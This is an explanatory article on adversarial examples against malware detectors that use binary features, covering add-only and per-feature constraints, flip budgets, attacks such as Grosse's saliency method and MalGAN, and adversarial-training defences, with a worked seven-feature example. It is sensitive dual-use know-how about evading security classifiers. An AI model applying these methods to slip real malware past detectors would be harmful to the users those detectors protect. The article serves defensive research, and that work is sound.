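# Constraints on adversarial examples for binary and discrete features: keeping the input's function and limiting bit flips

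## Binary feature vectors and the changes an attacker may make

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although the input's true class has not changed. Most research concerns images, where faint changes to the pixels can make a neural network mistake one object for another. In computer security, malware authors have a reason to exploit the same weakness, because they want detectors to classify their programs as harmless. Spam filters, document scanners and network monitors face similar attackers.

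Many security classifiers take as input a binary feature vector, a list of zeros and ones that each record whether a feature of a program or message is absent or present. An attacker can change this list only by changing the program or message itself, and a malicious program that no longer works is of no use to its author. This rules out some changes, but researchers disagree about which. Some allow the attacker only to add features. Others also allow removals, under rules for each feature, or impose rules that link features together. Some count an attack only if it produces a working program or message. How robust a detector appears depends heavily on which of these constraints is used.

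### From an app to a vector

A feature extractor is the program that turns an object into its feature vector. If it checks for m features, it maps every object to a point in {0,1}^m, the set of all lists of length m containing only zeros and ones. Position j holds 1 if the object has feature j, and 0 otherwise.

The usual test case comes from Android phones. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, presented a malware detector light enough to run on the phone itself, and later researchers have used its dataset and its features so often that "DREBIN" now names all three. The extractor does not run the app. It reads the manifest, a file in which every Android app declares its parts and what it needs from the phone, and it reads the disassembled code. From these it collects text strings in eight families. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against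 Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, counted the features in each family:

| Family | Read from | What a feature records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | the app asks for the camera, GPS and so on | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | manifest | the app asks to send SMS messages, for example | 3,812 |
| App components | manifest | the name of a screen or background service | 218,951 |
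| Filtered intents | manifest | a system event the app listens for, such as the end of start-up | 6,379 |
| Restricted API calls | code | a call to a system function that needs a permission | 733 |
| Used permissions | code | a permission the app both requests and uses | 70 |
| Suspicious API calls | code | a call common in malware, such as reading the device identifier | 315 |
| Network addresses | code | a host name, IP address or URL | 310,447 |

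Any string of the right kind that occurs in at least one app in the collection becomes a feature, which is why network addresses and component names account for about 97 percent of the roughly 545,000 features. Grosse and colleagues note that most of the addresses occur in hardly more than one app. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports a longer vector for a newer collection, with 1,461,078 DREBIN features for the 75,000 training apps of a 2025 competition in robust malware detection.

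Any single app has very few of these features. In the original dataset, the mean is 48 per app, or about one position in 11,000 set to 1, and 62 per malicious app. The app with the most features has 9,661. An attacker could in principle change hundreds of thousands of positions from 0 to 1, but usually only a few dozen from 1 to 0.

Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on these vectors, which assigns each feature s a weight w_s. An app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has, and the detector flags the app if the score exceeds a threshold t. For a malware family called FakeInstaller, which sends SMS messages to expensive numbers, the largest contributions came from a call that sends SMS messages (1.12), the permission to send them (0.84) and the telephony hardware feature implied by that permission (0.57). On apps collected between August 2010 and October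 2012, the detector detected 94 percent of the malware and flagged 1 percent of the harmless apps. The test included no attempts to evade the detector, and Arp and colleagues conceded that an attacker might lower a malicious app's score by adding benign features.

### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

Lowering the score in this way is evasion, in which the attacker alters an object after training has ended and does not change the classifier. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem. Studies of malware evasion nearly always look only at malware misclassified as benign because, as Grosse and colleagues reason, an honest developer has no interest in having an app classified as malware.

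In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how the score responds to each feature. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit objects and observe the result. Hiding the parameters gives a detector limited protection. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, point out that examples built against one model often fool another with a similar decision boundary, so an attacker without access to the real detector can build them against a substitute. They give this as their reason for testing only white-box attacks. The attacker in the 2025 competition was between the two cases, knowing the feature list, querying the detector without limit and seeing its confidence scores, but not knowing its weights.

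Attacks also differ in whether they operate on feature vectors or real objects. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, defines the terms for this distinction. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as apps, documents or messages, and the feature space is the set of all feature vectors. The extractor φ maps each object z to its vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign, with constraints on δ that are meant to reflect which changes are possible in real objects. A problem-space attack has to produce an altered object.

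Turning a vector back into an object is the hard part because φ has no inverse. Two different apps can have the same vector, and some vectors match no app. For example, DREBIN's "used permissions" include only permissions that the app also requests, so no app can have a vector that marks a permission as used but not requested. Changing an app to alter one feature may also alter others. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues therefore warn that finding a vector that evades the detector does not guarantee that a functional app matches it. ELLIS's announcement of the competition they entered, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, lists separate tracks for feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks, and the gradual change of apps over time.

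### Why images are a poor guide

The theory of adversarial examples developed around images, whose pixels can change by very small amounts. Any such change still produces an image, and if all the changes are small, a person sees the same content as before. Researchers can therefore treat numerical closeness as a proxy for sameness of meaning and allow the attacker to use any image within some small distance of the original.

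Neither property carries over to a binary vector that describes software. Each feature is either present or absent. A program is malicious because of what it does, and nobody checks whether its vector still resembles the original. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether the program still behaves the same way. An attacker might add a hundred unused entries to the manifest without altering the app's behaviour, whereas removing one permission could stop it from working.

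For software, then, a researcher has to state which positions may change and in which direction. Pierazzi and colleagues express this as a lower and an upper bound on each component of δ. On a binary vector a component can only be −1 (feature removed), 0 (unchanged) or +1 (feature added), and a lower bound of 0 forbids removal. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, write S(x) for the set of vectors that preserve the function of the malware x. This is the permitted set, and everything the attacker can achieve lies inside it. They take it to contain exactly the vectors that keep every 1 of the original:

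S(x) = { x′ ∈ {0,1}^m : x′_j = 1 wherever x_j = 1 }

The attacker can change any 0 in x to 1 but must keep every 1, so x has 2^(m − n) permitted versions, including itself, where m is the number of features and n is the number of ones in x. With three features, the malware [1,0,0] has four permitted versions and [0,1,1] has two. For an average malicious app in DREBIN, the exponent is about 545,000, so there are far too many versions to list even though the attacker can't remove features.

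### Counting flips

Many studies also cap the total amount of change, and here too the habits of image research mislead. The usual cap for images is the maximum norm, the largest change at any single position:

‖x′ − x‖_∞ = max_j |x′_j − x_j|

A small L∞ distance between two images guarantees that no pixel has shifted far. Between two different binary vectors, this distance is always 1, whether they differ in one position or half a million, so a cap below 1 forbids every change and a cap of 1 allows all 2^m vectors. Grosse et al. and Podschwadt and Takabi both set the L∞ norm aside for this reason.

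Some attacks still cap the change to each feature at a fraction. Irawan and Atmajaya (2026), in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, attack detectors that use static features of about 100,000 Android apps, with a maximum-norm cap of 0.10. They report that the F1 score (a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms) falls by 68 to 84 percent. A change of 0.10 makes sense for a continuous feature, but an app either has a binary feature or lacks it, so no real app corresponds to such a change.

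The natural measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two vectors differ:

d(x, x′) = Σ_j |x′_j − x_j|

For binary vectors, the number of flipped bits equals both the L1 norm of the difference, which Grosse and colleagues use, and the L0 norm, which Podschwadt and Takabi use. The Euclidean distance is the square root of this number, so it ranks changes in the same order.

A flip budget k is the largest Hamming distance allowed between the original feature vector and the modified one. Grosse and colleagues chose k = 20 based on the number of features in real apps. A malicious app with the average of 62 features would have at most 82 after the attack, and a quarter of the malware in the dataset already has more than 83.

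Reported robustness depends heavily on k, so a result at one value of k doesn't fully describe a detector. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that in the feature-space track of the 2025 competition, the baseline DREBIN detector caught 77.3 percent of malware before any attack, 0.5 percent when the attacker could change up to 25 features, and none at 100. Their own detector, which won that track, fell from 78.3 percent to 43.3 percent at 25 changes and 19.9 percent at 100. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked PAD-SMA, a defended Android detector, and succeeded in 36.34 percent of cases with fewer than 10 changed features and 94.56 percent with no limit.

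The budget limits how many bits the attacker may flip, but not which ones. The competition, for example, let its attacker add features of certain types but never remove them. The effect such a rule can have is easiest to see in a detector small enough to work through by hand.

### A detector with seven features

Suppose a linear detector checks an app for seven features, with these weights:

| | Feature | Weight |
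|---|---|---|
| 1 | SMS permission | +2 |
| 2 | reads device identifier | +1.5 |
| 3 | suspicious network address | +1 |
| 4 | advertising library | −1 |
| 5 | home-screen widget | −1.5 |
| 6 | camera declared | −0.5 |
| 7 | downloads content at run time | +0.8 |

The score is the sum of the weights of the features present plus a constant bias of −1.2, and an app is classified as malicious if its score is above 0. The weights are invented, but the formula has the same form as the original DREBIN detector's, with the threshold included in the bias. Features more typical of harmless apps have negative weights.

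The malware has only features 1, 2 and 3, so its vector is x = [1,1,1,0,0,0,0]. It scores 2 + 1.5 + 1 − 1.2 = 3.3, and the detector flags it. We assume the attacker knows all the weights, which is the worst case for the defender.

If the attacker may only add features, the three ones stay and the other four positions are free, which gives 2^4 = 16 permitted vectors. Adding features 4, 5 and 6 lowers the score by 1, 1.5 and 0.5, while adding feature 7 raises it. The lowest reachable score, with features 4, 5 and 6 added and 7 left out, is therefore 3.3 − 3 = 0.3. This is still above 0, so none of the 16 vectors scores as benign, and a larger flip budget or a better search algorithm would not help the attacker.

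If the attacker may flip any bit, all 2^7 = 128 vectors become available. One flip is not enough, because it lowers the score by at most 2. Two flips can be enough. Clearing features 1 and 2 lowers the score by 3.5 to −0.2, which the detector classifies as benign. Clearing feature 1 and adding the widget also gives −0.2. With no limit on flips, the score can fall to −4.2.

Both calculations use the same weights and malware, so the constraint accounts for the whole difference in results. Under the first rule, a researcher would report an attack success rate of zero on this sample, and under the second, a successful attack with a budget of two. The zero success rate holds only for this sample. Malware with only features 1 and 3 scores 1.8, and adding the advertising library and the widget lowers the score to −0.7, so additions are enough for that app.

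The two-flip attack on the first sample is real only if the altered app still works as malware, and the vector does not record whether it does. If the malware makes money by sending SMS messages, it can no longer do so without the SMS permission, and its true class may have changed. In that case the altered vector is not an adversarial example, and the detector has made no mistake. If the harm instead comes from what the app sends to the suspicious address, and it can send this without the SMS permission or the device identifier, the app is still working malware and the detector has missed it.

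## Allowing additions only

The add-only constraint avoids most of this doubt by forbidding the removal of features. Since the malware keeps all its original features, researchers assume that it still works.

### The case for the constraint

Adding material that a program never uses usually doesn't change how the program runs. An extra permission in an Android manifest, an imported Windows function that the code never calls or an empty object in a PDF changes the feature vector but not the behaviour. Removing a feature is riskier. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) gives the example of WriteFile, a Windows function for writing to files. A program without it can't write files in the normal way, so malware that depends on it may break.

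Additions also take less work than removals. Before removing a feature, the attacker has to find out which parts of the program depend on it, and may have to rewrite them. An added feature only has to stay unused. The same addition therefore works in many programs, and an attacker can automate it without the source code. Allowing only additions also helps researchers, because one rule covers every feature and they can generate thousands of altered vectors during training without running any programs.

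Static detectors are especially vulnerable to added features that the program never uses. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *More Is Never Less* that the extractor lists the features it finds but can discard the relations between them, such as which function calls which. It then records a 1 for an imported function whether or not the program uses it. In a linear detector, enough added features with negative weights outweigh the evidence of malice, even though all of that evidence is still present. Herzog and colleagues point out that the first layer of a neural network on binary vectors computes weighted sums in the same way. A monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a program gains a feature, would prevent this evasion, but most detectors are not monotone.

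An attacker who can also remove features can do everything an add-only attacker can, so a detector that additions alone defeat is no safer against the stronger attacker. But a detector that withstands additions may still fail when features can be removed, as the seven-feature detector showed. Add-only tests therefore give much better evidence that a detector is weak than that it is strong.

Neither assumption behind the additions-only rule is strictly true. Some additions interfere with a program, such as a new function call that actually runs, so Grosse and colleagues let the attacker add only features from a list they consider safe. Some removals are also possible. Herzog and colleagues allow only additions in their tests but acknowledge that attackers can remove or disguise features too. Another objection is that a defender could strip out unused additions before extracting the features.

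### From spam filters to PDF files

The idea is older than the term "adversarial example". According to Herzog and colleagues, Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that spammers could get past filters by adding a few "good words", words typical of legitimate email. The filters recorded which words a message contained, not their order, so spammers could leave the sales pitch unchanged.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, made the constraint part of a general attack. Most earlier studies let the attacker change any feature and limited only the amount of change. Biggio and colleagues objected that many real domains are stricter and that removing content from a malicious PDF "is not feasible". If g is the detector's score and x⁰ the original malware, their attacker looks for the vector x that solves

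minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Any feature f that can only grow must satisfy the condition x⁰_f ≤ x_f. On binary vectors, this is the add-only constraint, and if d is the Hamming distance, d_max is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip. The attacker aims for the lowest possible score because the defender could move the threshold slightly and stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary.

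Following the gradient of g can lead to vectors unlike any in the training data, and the score is unreliable for such vectors. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a "mimicry" term, which rewards closeness to known harmless samples. This term makes evasion more likely but may require more changes. They also warn that adding content to a PDF can change several features at once, which a rule for individual bits doesn't capture.

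Later attacks on PDF detectors also relied on additions. Herzog and colleagues report that in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDFs and reduced the scores of PDFrate, a malware detector, from nearly 100 percent to a median of about 33 percent. *PDF-Malware* (2021) avoids removing objects because doing so usually changes how the file behaves and probably how it looks, which is a weaker reason than Biggio and colleagues give. Its white-box attack added empty objects and evaded a neural network in more than 98 percent of cases. Most infected files in the training data contained the malicious payload and little else, so a file with enough objects looked normal. The high success rate may reflect a quirk of that dataset as much as a general weakness of PDF detectors.

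### Twenty additions to an Android manifest

Grosse and colleagues applied the constraint to neural networks trained on DREBIN features from 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to four, the number of neurons per layer from 10 to 300, and the share of malware in each training batch. Networks with two layers of 200 neurons had the best balance, with about 98 percent accuracy.

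The attack may add only manifest features, which make up about 234,000 of the 545,000 in total. Grosse and colleagues argue that adding one takes a single extra line in the manifest and doesn't interfere with what the app does, whereas changes to code would need more care. They cap the additions at 20.

The attack chooses which features to add using a method adapted from image research, based on saliency, meaning how strongly each input feature affects the output. It calculates the derivative of F₀(x), the network's probability that the app is benign, with respect to every feature. Among the manifest features that are still 0, it sets the one with the largest derivative to 1. It then recalculates the derivatives, because they describe the effect of a very small change and a flip is a large one. The process repeats until the network labels the app benign, the attack reaches the cap, or no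 available feature has a positive derivative.

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks, which then misclassified between 35 and 84 percent of the malware they had previously detected. The average number of additions ranged from 10.5 to 17.8, depending on the network. Grosse and colleagues summarise the misclassification rate as about 60 to 80 percent, leaving aside what they call corner cases. The rate varied erratically between networks. For a network with two layers of 10 neurons, it rose from 56 to 84 percent when the share of malware in the training batches went from 40 to 50 percent. For the more accurate networks with two layers of 200 neurons, it was between 63 and 78 percent.

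They also tried several defences on the networks with two layers of 200 neurons. Giving the network fewer features generally made it easier to fool, because each remaining feature had more influence. A network trained only on manifest features, all of which the attacker could add, misclassified up to 99 percent of the altered malware. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, lowered the misclassification rate to 38.5 percent in the best case but made the detector miss more unaltered malware.

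Retraining on adversarial examples helped only slightly. With 100 extra examples, the rate for one network fell from 73 to 67 percent, and with 250 it rose to as much as 79 percent. Grosse and colleagues generated these examples once, against the original network, and suggested that generating new ones for each new network might work better.

### MalGAN

Grosse and colleagues' attack is white-box, while Hu and Tan's, MalGAN, is black-box except that the attacker knows which features the detector uses. MalGAN adapts the generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces additions to malware. The substitute detector learns to reproduce the real detector's classifications, so the attacker can use the substitute's gradients in place of the real detector's, which are unavailable.

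The generator takes a malware vector m and ten random numbers, which let it propose different additions for the same malware. For every feature it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Together these numbers form a vector o, and rounding them at 0.5 gives a binary vector o′. The altered malware is

m′ = m OR o′

The OR applies to each position separately, so m′ has a 1 wherever m or o′ has one. The generator therefore can't remove an original feature.

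The binary vector m′ gives the generator no gradient to learn from, so during training Hu and Tan replace it with max(m, o), again position by position. Where m is 1, the maximum is 1 whatever the generator outputs, so no gradient passes. Where m is 0, the maximum equals the generator's output and the gradient passes through, so the generator learns only about features that it can add.

MalGAN can only change features from 0 to 1, but it does not limit the number of changes, which is the Hamming distance between the original and modified feature vectors. The generator is trained to lower the substitute detector's malice score, with no penalty for additions. Hu and Tan use 160 features, each recording whether a program calls a particular Windows system function, and MalGAN may set all 160 to 1 if that lowers the score.

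Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on 180,000 programs, about 30 percent of them malware, against five types of detector and a sixth that combined their votes. Before the attack, each detected between 92 and 96 percent of the malware in the test set. Afterward, the random forest detected 0.19 percent, the decision tree 0.16 percent and the others none. When MalGAN and the detectors were trained on different data, the decision tree had the highest detection rate after the attack, at 2.11 percent.

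Hu and Tan contrast these figures with Grosse and colleagues' lower success rates and note that MalGAN worked without access to the model. The results are not directly comparable, because Grosse and colleagues allowed only 20 additions among hundreds of thousands of features, all in the manifest, while MalGAN could add any or all of the features in its vector.

Later systems changed other parts of the design. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), Improved MalGAN, by Kawai and colleagues, needs only one malware sample and trains the generator and the detector on different lists of system functions. GAPGAN also adds content, but it works on raw bytes and appends generated data to the end of a file.

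### Training against the worst addition

Al-Dujaili and colleagues use the add-only constraint for defence. They generate new adversarial examples at every training step, instead of retraining on a fixed set as Grosse and colleagues did. The permitted set is S(x) from the previous section, which they write as all the vectors x′ for which x AND x′ = x, with AND applied at each position.

A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on a vector x whose true label is y. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Al-Dujaili and colleagues instead make it small for the worst permitted version of each sample:

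min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here E is the average over samples. The inner maximum is the attacker's best choice against the current network, and the outer minimum is the defender's response. In practice they search for the maximum only on malware and leave harmless programs unaltered.

For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem supports training in this way by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction in which the defender can reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the attacker has found the true maximum, but S(x) is too large to check in full, so the training relies on an approximate search. If the search misses the harmful additions, the network never trains on them.

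### Four ways to search the permitted set

Al-Dujaili and colleagues define four search methods that use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to estimate whether increasing each feature would increase the network's error. Each method starts from the original malware x and takes a fixed number of steps.

The first, dFGSM, is a version of the fast gradient sign method from image research. It treats each bit as a number between 0 and 1. At every step it raises the features with a positive gradient by a small amount ε and lowers those with a negative gradient by the same amount, keeping all values between 0 and 1. After the last step it rounds each value to 1 if it exceeds a threshold α and to 0 otherwise. The "d" stands for deterministic, because the threshold is fixed.

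The randomised version, rFGSM, takes the same steps but draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with 70 percent probability. If the steps leave many intermediate values, different runs can produce different altered vectors for the same malware.

Bit gradient ascent (BGA) flips whole bits at every step. It flips bit j if

(1 − 2x_j) · ∂L/∂x_j ≥ ‖∇L‖₂ / √m

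The factor 1 − 2x_j is +1 for a bit that is 0 and −1 for a bit that is 1, so the left-hand side estimates how much the loss would rise if the bit flipped. BGA flips every bit for which this estimate is at least as large as the right-hand side, which is the root mean square of the gradient's components.

Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) calculates the same gains but flips only the bit with the largest one.

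These calculations can remove original features, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues combine the result with x through an OR, as in MalGAN, to restore any original 1 that the search has cleared. dFGSM and rFGSM do this once, after rounding, while BGA and BCA do it at every step. dFGSM and rFGSM then keep either the rounded vector or the original, whichever has the higher loss, and BGA and BCA keep the vector with the highest loss among all those they have visited.

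Because dFGSM and rFGSM make this correction only after taking their steps, the malware's original features can fall towards 0 along the way, and later gradients may be computed for a program that the attacker isn't allowed to produce. Biggio and colleagues had already noted that gradient methods in discrete spaces pass through such infeasible regions.

### The searches on the seven-feature detector

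The toy detector from the previous section shows how much the search method matters. The malware has features 1, 2 and 3 and scores 3.3. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s, the gradient for each feature is its negated weight times a positive factor that is the same for all seven features. The table omits this factor because it doesn't affect any of the choices.

| | Feature | Bit in x | Gradient | Estimated gain from a flip |
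|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SMS permission | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | reads device identifier | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | suspicious network address | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | advertising library | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | home-screen widget | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | camera declared | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | downloads content at run time | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

With 50 steps of 0.02, dFGSM raises features 4, 5 and 6 from 0 to 1 and lowers features 1, 2 and 3 from 1 to 0. Feature 7 stays at 0. The OR restores features 1, 2 and 3, which gives [1,1,1,1,1,1,0] and a score of 0.3, the lowest that additions can reach. rFGSM gives the same result because every value has reached 0 or 1, so the random thresholds make no difference.

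For BGA, the root mean square of the gradient is √(11.39 / 7), or about 1.28. Features 1, 2 and 5 have larger gains, so BGA flips all three. The OR then restores 1 and 2, leaving the widget as the only addition and a score of 1.8. The gradient of a linear detector always has the same direction, so the gains for features 4 and 6 never reach the threshold and later steps add nothing.

BCA finds the largest gain at feature 1, the SMS permission, and clears it. The OR sets it back to 1, which restores the previous vector, so the next step calculates the same gains and clears the same feature. The score stays at 3.3 however many steps BCA takes. This happens with any fixed network once the largest gain belongs to an original feature, because every later step repeats the last.

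This could have been a slip in the printed definition, but the code that Al-Dujaili and colleagues released, ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), works the same way. Its BCA function ranks all the bits, including the original ones, flips the highest-ranked one and then applies the OR. Its version of Grosse and colleagues' method multiplies the gradient by 1 − x_j, which excludes every existing feature. On the toy detector, that method adds features 5, 4 and 6 in turn and reaches 0.3.

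No search can evade the detector with this malware. For the malware with only features 1 and 3, which scores 1.8, evasion depends on the search. Grosse and colleagues' method adds the widget and then the advertising library, which lowers the score to −0.7 and evades the detector. Both dFGSM and rFGSM also add the camera and reach −1.2. BGA adds only the widget and stops at 0.3, while BCA stays at 1.8. A researcher who tested the detector with only BGA or BCA would wrongly report that this malware can't evade it by additions.

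### The Windows experiment

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested their methods on Windows programs described by 22,761 features, each recording whether a program imports a particular system function. They took labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many virus scanners. A file counted as harmless if no scanner flagged it and as malicious if more than half did. They kept 3,800 of the 19,000 files of each kind for testing.

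They trained six versions of a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. One trained on unaltered malware, four trained with the searches above, and one with Grosse and colleagues' method. They then attacked every network with every method, using 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of malware that each network labelled benign:

| Training | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues |
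|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

These percentages include malware the network missed before the attack, so they are slightly higher than attack success rates. For example, the 35.0 percent in the last column for the network trained with rFGSM means that about 31 percent of the malware it detected before the attack evaded detection afterward.

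Adding features fools the network almost every time if it has not been adversarially trained. Grosse and colleagues' method adds one feature per step, so it adds at most about 50 of the 22,761. The other three attacks that reach 99.7 percent can add any number of features.

Training on adversarial examples helps most against the attack that generated them. The trained network misses hardly any more malware under that attack than under no attack, but another attack limited to the same permitted additions can still defeat it. The clearest case is the network trained with dFGSM, whose miss rate stays at 6.4 percent under dFGSM but rises to 99.2 percent under Grosse and colleagues' attack.

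Training with rFGSM gives the best results overall, although Grosse and colleagues' attack still gets about a third of the malware past the network. It also raises the share of harmless programs flagged as malware from 8.2 to 11.8 percent, or roughly 137 more of the 3,800 in the test set. Overall accuracy falls only from 91.9 to 91.3 percent, because the network also detects slightly more unaltered malware.

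Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the success of rFGSM to its randomness. They counted the distinct malware vectors used to train each network and found about four times as many with rFGSM as with ordinary training. The ratio was 3.5 for BGA, 2.6 for dFGSM, 1.6 for Grosse and colleagues' method and 1.0 for BCA. They report that robustness correlates with this count, but six networks are weak evidence for a correlation. Four versions of each program are also a tiny fraction of the permitted set, whose size is 2 raised to a power in the thousands. The count may matter less than whether the search finds the versions that the network is most likely to misclassify.

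The results for BCA match what the stall would produce. Against the network trained on unaltered malware, BCA succeeds 41.7 percent of the time and Grosse and colleagues' method 99.7 percent, although both flip one bit per step. BCA chooses bits using the loss, while the other method uses the benign output, but in a network with two output probabilities that add up to 1, both rank the missing features in essentially the same order. The main difference is that BCA also ranks the features already present. Training with BCA produced no more distinct vectors than ordinary training, as expected if the search often returned the original malware. The resulting network was almost as easy to evade with dFGSM or rFGSM as the undefended one. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not discuss the stall, and the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, but it is the most likely explanation.

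All the rates in the table are lower bounds on what an add-only attacker could achieve, because they measure only how often five particular searches succeeded. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used the same number of steps against every network and, for dFGSM and rFGSM, the same step size. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticise this practice in malware research generally, arguing that gradient attacks with few steps and fixed settings fail to expose a defence's weaknesses. They also test rFGSM training as a defence. Podschwadt and Takabi had earlier made their own measurements of evasion rates for these algorithms.

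Verwer, Nadeem and Hammerschmidt (2020) describe a competition in which nine teams attacked and defended malware detectors. GRAMS, a family of methods that search directly among discrete changes while preserving the malware's function, won both tracks and outperformed methods that relied purely on gradients.

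## Allowing removals under rules for each feature

The add-only constraint is stricter than necessary because it treats every feature of the malware as essential. A feature often records only one way of doing something, and a programmer can use another. For example, malware that writes a value to the Windows registry, a central store of settings, could write it to a file or keep it in memory instead. The registry call would disappear from the feature vector, and the malware would do as much harm as before.

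This example comes from Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*. They argue that attackers already vary their code to reach the same goal in different ways, and could even write their own versions of key operating system functions. If so, a test that forbids all removals misses something real attackers do. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) still takes the opposite view, letting the attacker increase features but not decrease them, on the grounds that decreasing them would break the file.

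### Six strategies on emulated Windows files

Stokes and colleagues studied how programs behave when they run, rather than what their files contain. A commercial antivirus engine ran each Windows file in an emulator, software that imitates a computer, and logged the text strings the file unpacked in memory and the system functions it called. From these logs they derived three kinds of binary feature: a particular string, a particular value passed to a particular function, and a particular sequence of three consecutive calls. They kept the 50,000 most informative features out of tens of millions. Their dataset had 2,373,671 files with distinct feature vectors, and they used 580,756 of them for testing.

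Adding features is harder here than in an Android manifest. A log of a program's calls doesn't include functions the program never calls, so an attacker can add two of the three kinds of feature only with code that runs.

The attacks are white-box and flip one feature per step, recalculating the derivatives each time. The first strategy removes the feature that contributes most to a malicious label, the second adds the one that contributes most to a benign label, and the third alternates between removing and adding. Each strategy also has a randomised version, which picks any feature that contributes to the relevant label instead of the one that contributes most.

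Stokes and colleagues chart the success rates and report that removing features and alternating between removals and additions were generally the two most effective strategies, ahead of adding alone. Against a network hardened by distillation, removal alone worked best. Strategies guided by derivatives fooled the networks more often than random ones with the same number of flips. After 20 flips, networks with a single hidden layer were the easiest to fool, and groups of three or five networks that classified each file by vote were the hardest. Stokes and colleagues call the ranking of strategies fortunate for defenders, because removing features may take the attacker more work than adding them.

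None of these attacks altered a file. Stokes and colleagues say they could not alter theirs because most malware is packed or encrypted and they had more than two million files. They acknowledge that removing important malicious content might make the malware harmless, but they assume that the attacker can re-implement whatever the removed features did.

A success in this experiment therefore means that the network labels a vector benign, on the assumption that some working malware has that vector. This assumption is reasonable for removing one registry call. It is much less reasonable for 20 removals in a row, particularly because the guided strategy first removes the strongest signs of malice, which are the features most likely to record the harmful behaviour.

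### A separate rule for each feature

A compromise is to decide for each feature which changes to allow. For example, the attacker may be able to hide a network address but not remove a permission the program needs. Each feature then has one of four rules: the attacker may only set it, only clear it, do both or do neither.

Let a_j be 1 if the attacker may set feature j and 0 otherwise, and let r_j be 1 if the attacker may clear it and 0 otherwise. The change δ_j = x′_j − x_j then has to satisfy

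−r_j ≤ δ_j ≤ a_j

The same rules give a lower bound l_j and an upper bound u_j on each coordinate of the altered vector:

S(x) = { x′ ∈ {0,1}^m : l_j ≤ x′_j ≤ u_j for every j }

where l_j = x_j(1 − r_j) and u_j = max(x_j, a_j). If the two bounds are equal, the attacker can't change the feature. If they are 0 and 1, the feature is free, and f free features give 2^f permitted vectors. The add-only constraint is the special case in which every a_j is 1 and every r_j is 0. Grosse and colleagues' attack on Android manifests also fits, with a_j = 1 for manifest features only.

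Software can enforce these rules as easily as the add-only constraint. For any binary vector x′, computing (x′ OR l) AND u restores the 1s that the attacker must keep and removes the 1s that the attacker may not add.

Suppose the malware in the seven-feature example can hide its suspicious network address, feature 3, but needs the SMS permission and the device identifier. The attacker may still add any of the four missing features, so five features can now change. This gives 32 permitted vectors, compared with 16 under the add-only constraint and 128 with no constraint.

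The malware starts with a score of 3.3. Clearing feature 3 lowers the score to 2.3, adding the home-screen widget lowers it to 0.8, and adding the advertising library lowers it to −0.2, which the detector classifies as benign. Two flips aren't enough, because the two largest reductions total only 2.5. Of the 32 vectors, only this one and the same vector with the camera added, which scores −0.7, evade the detector.

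This malware could not be disguised when the attacker could only add features, but it can be once the attacker is allowed to clear a single feature. The best attack with k flips is easy to calculate because the detector is linear and each rule concerns one feature. It makes the k permitted flips with the largest gains. Deciding which features the attacker can really clear is harder.

### Rules for Android apps

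*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) considers two kinds of attacker for the DREBIN features. One may add any feature. The other may also remove features that the extractor reads from the app's code, but not those it reads from the manifest.

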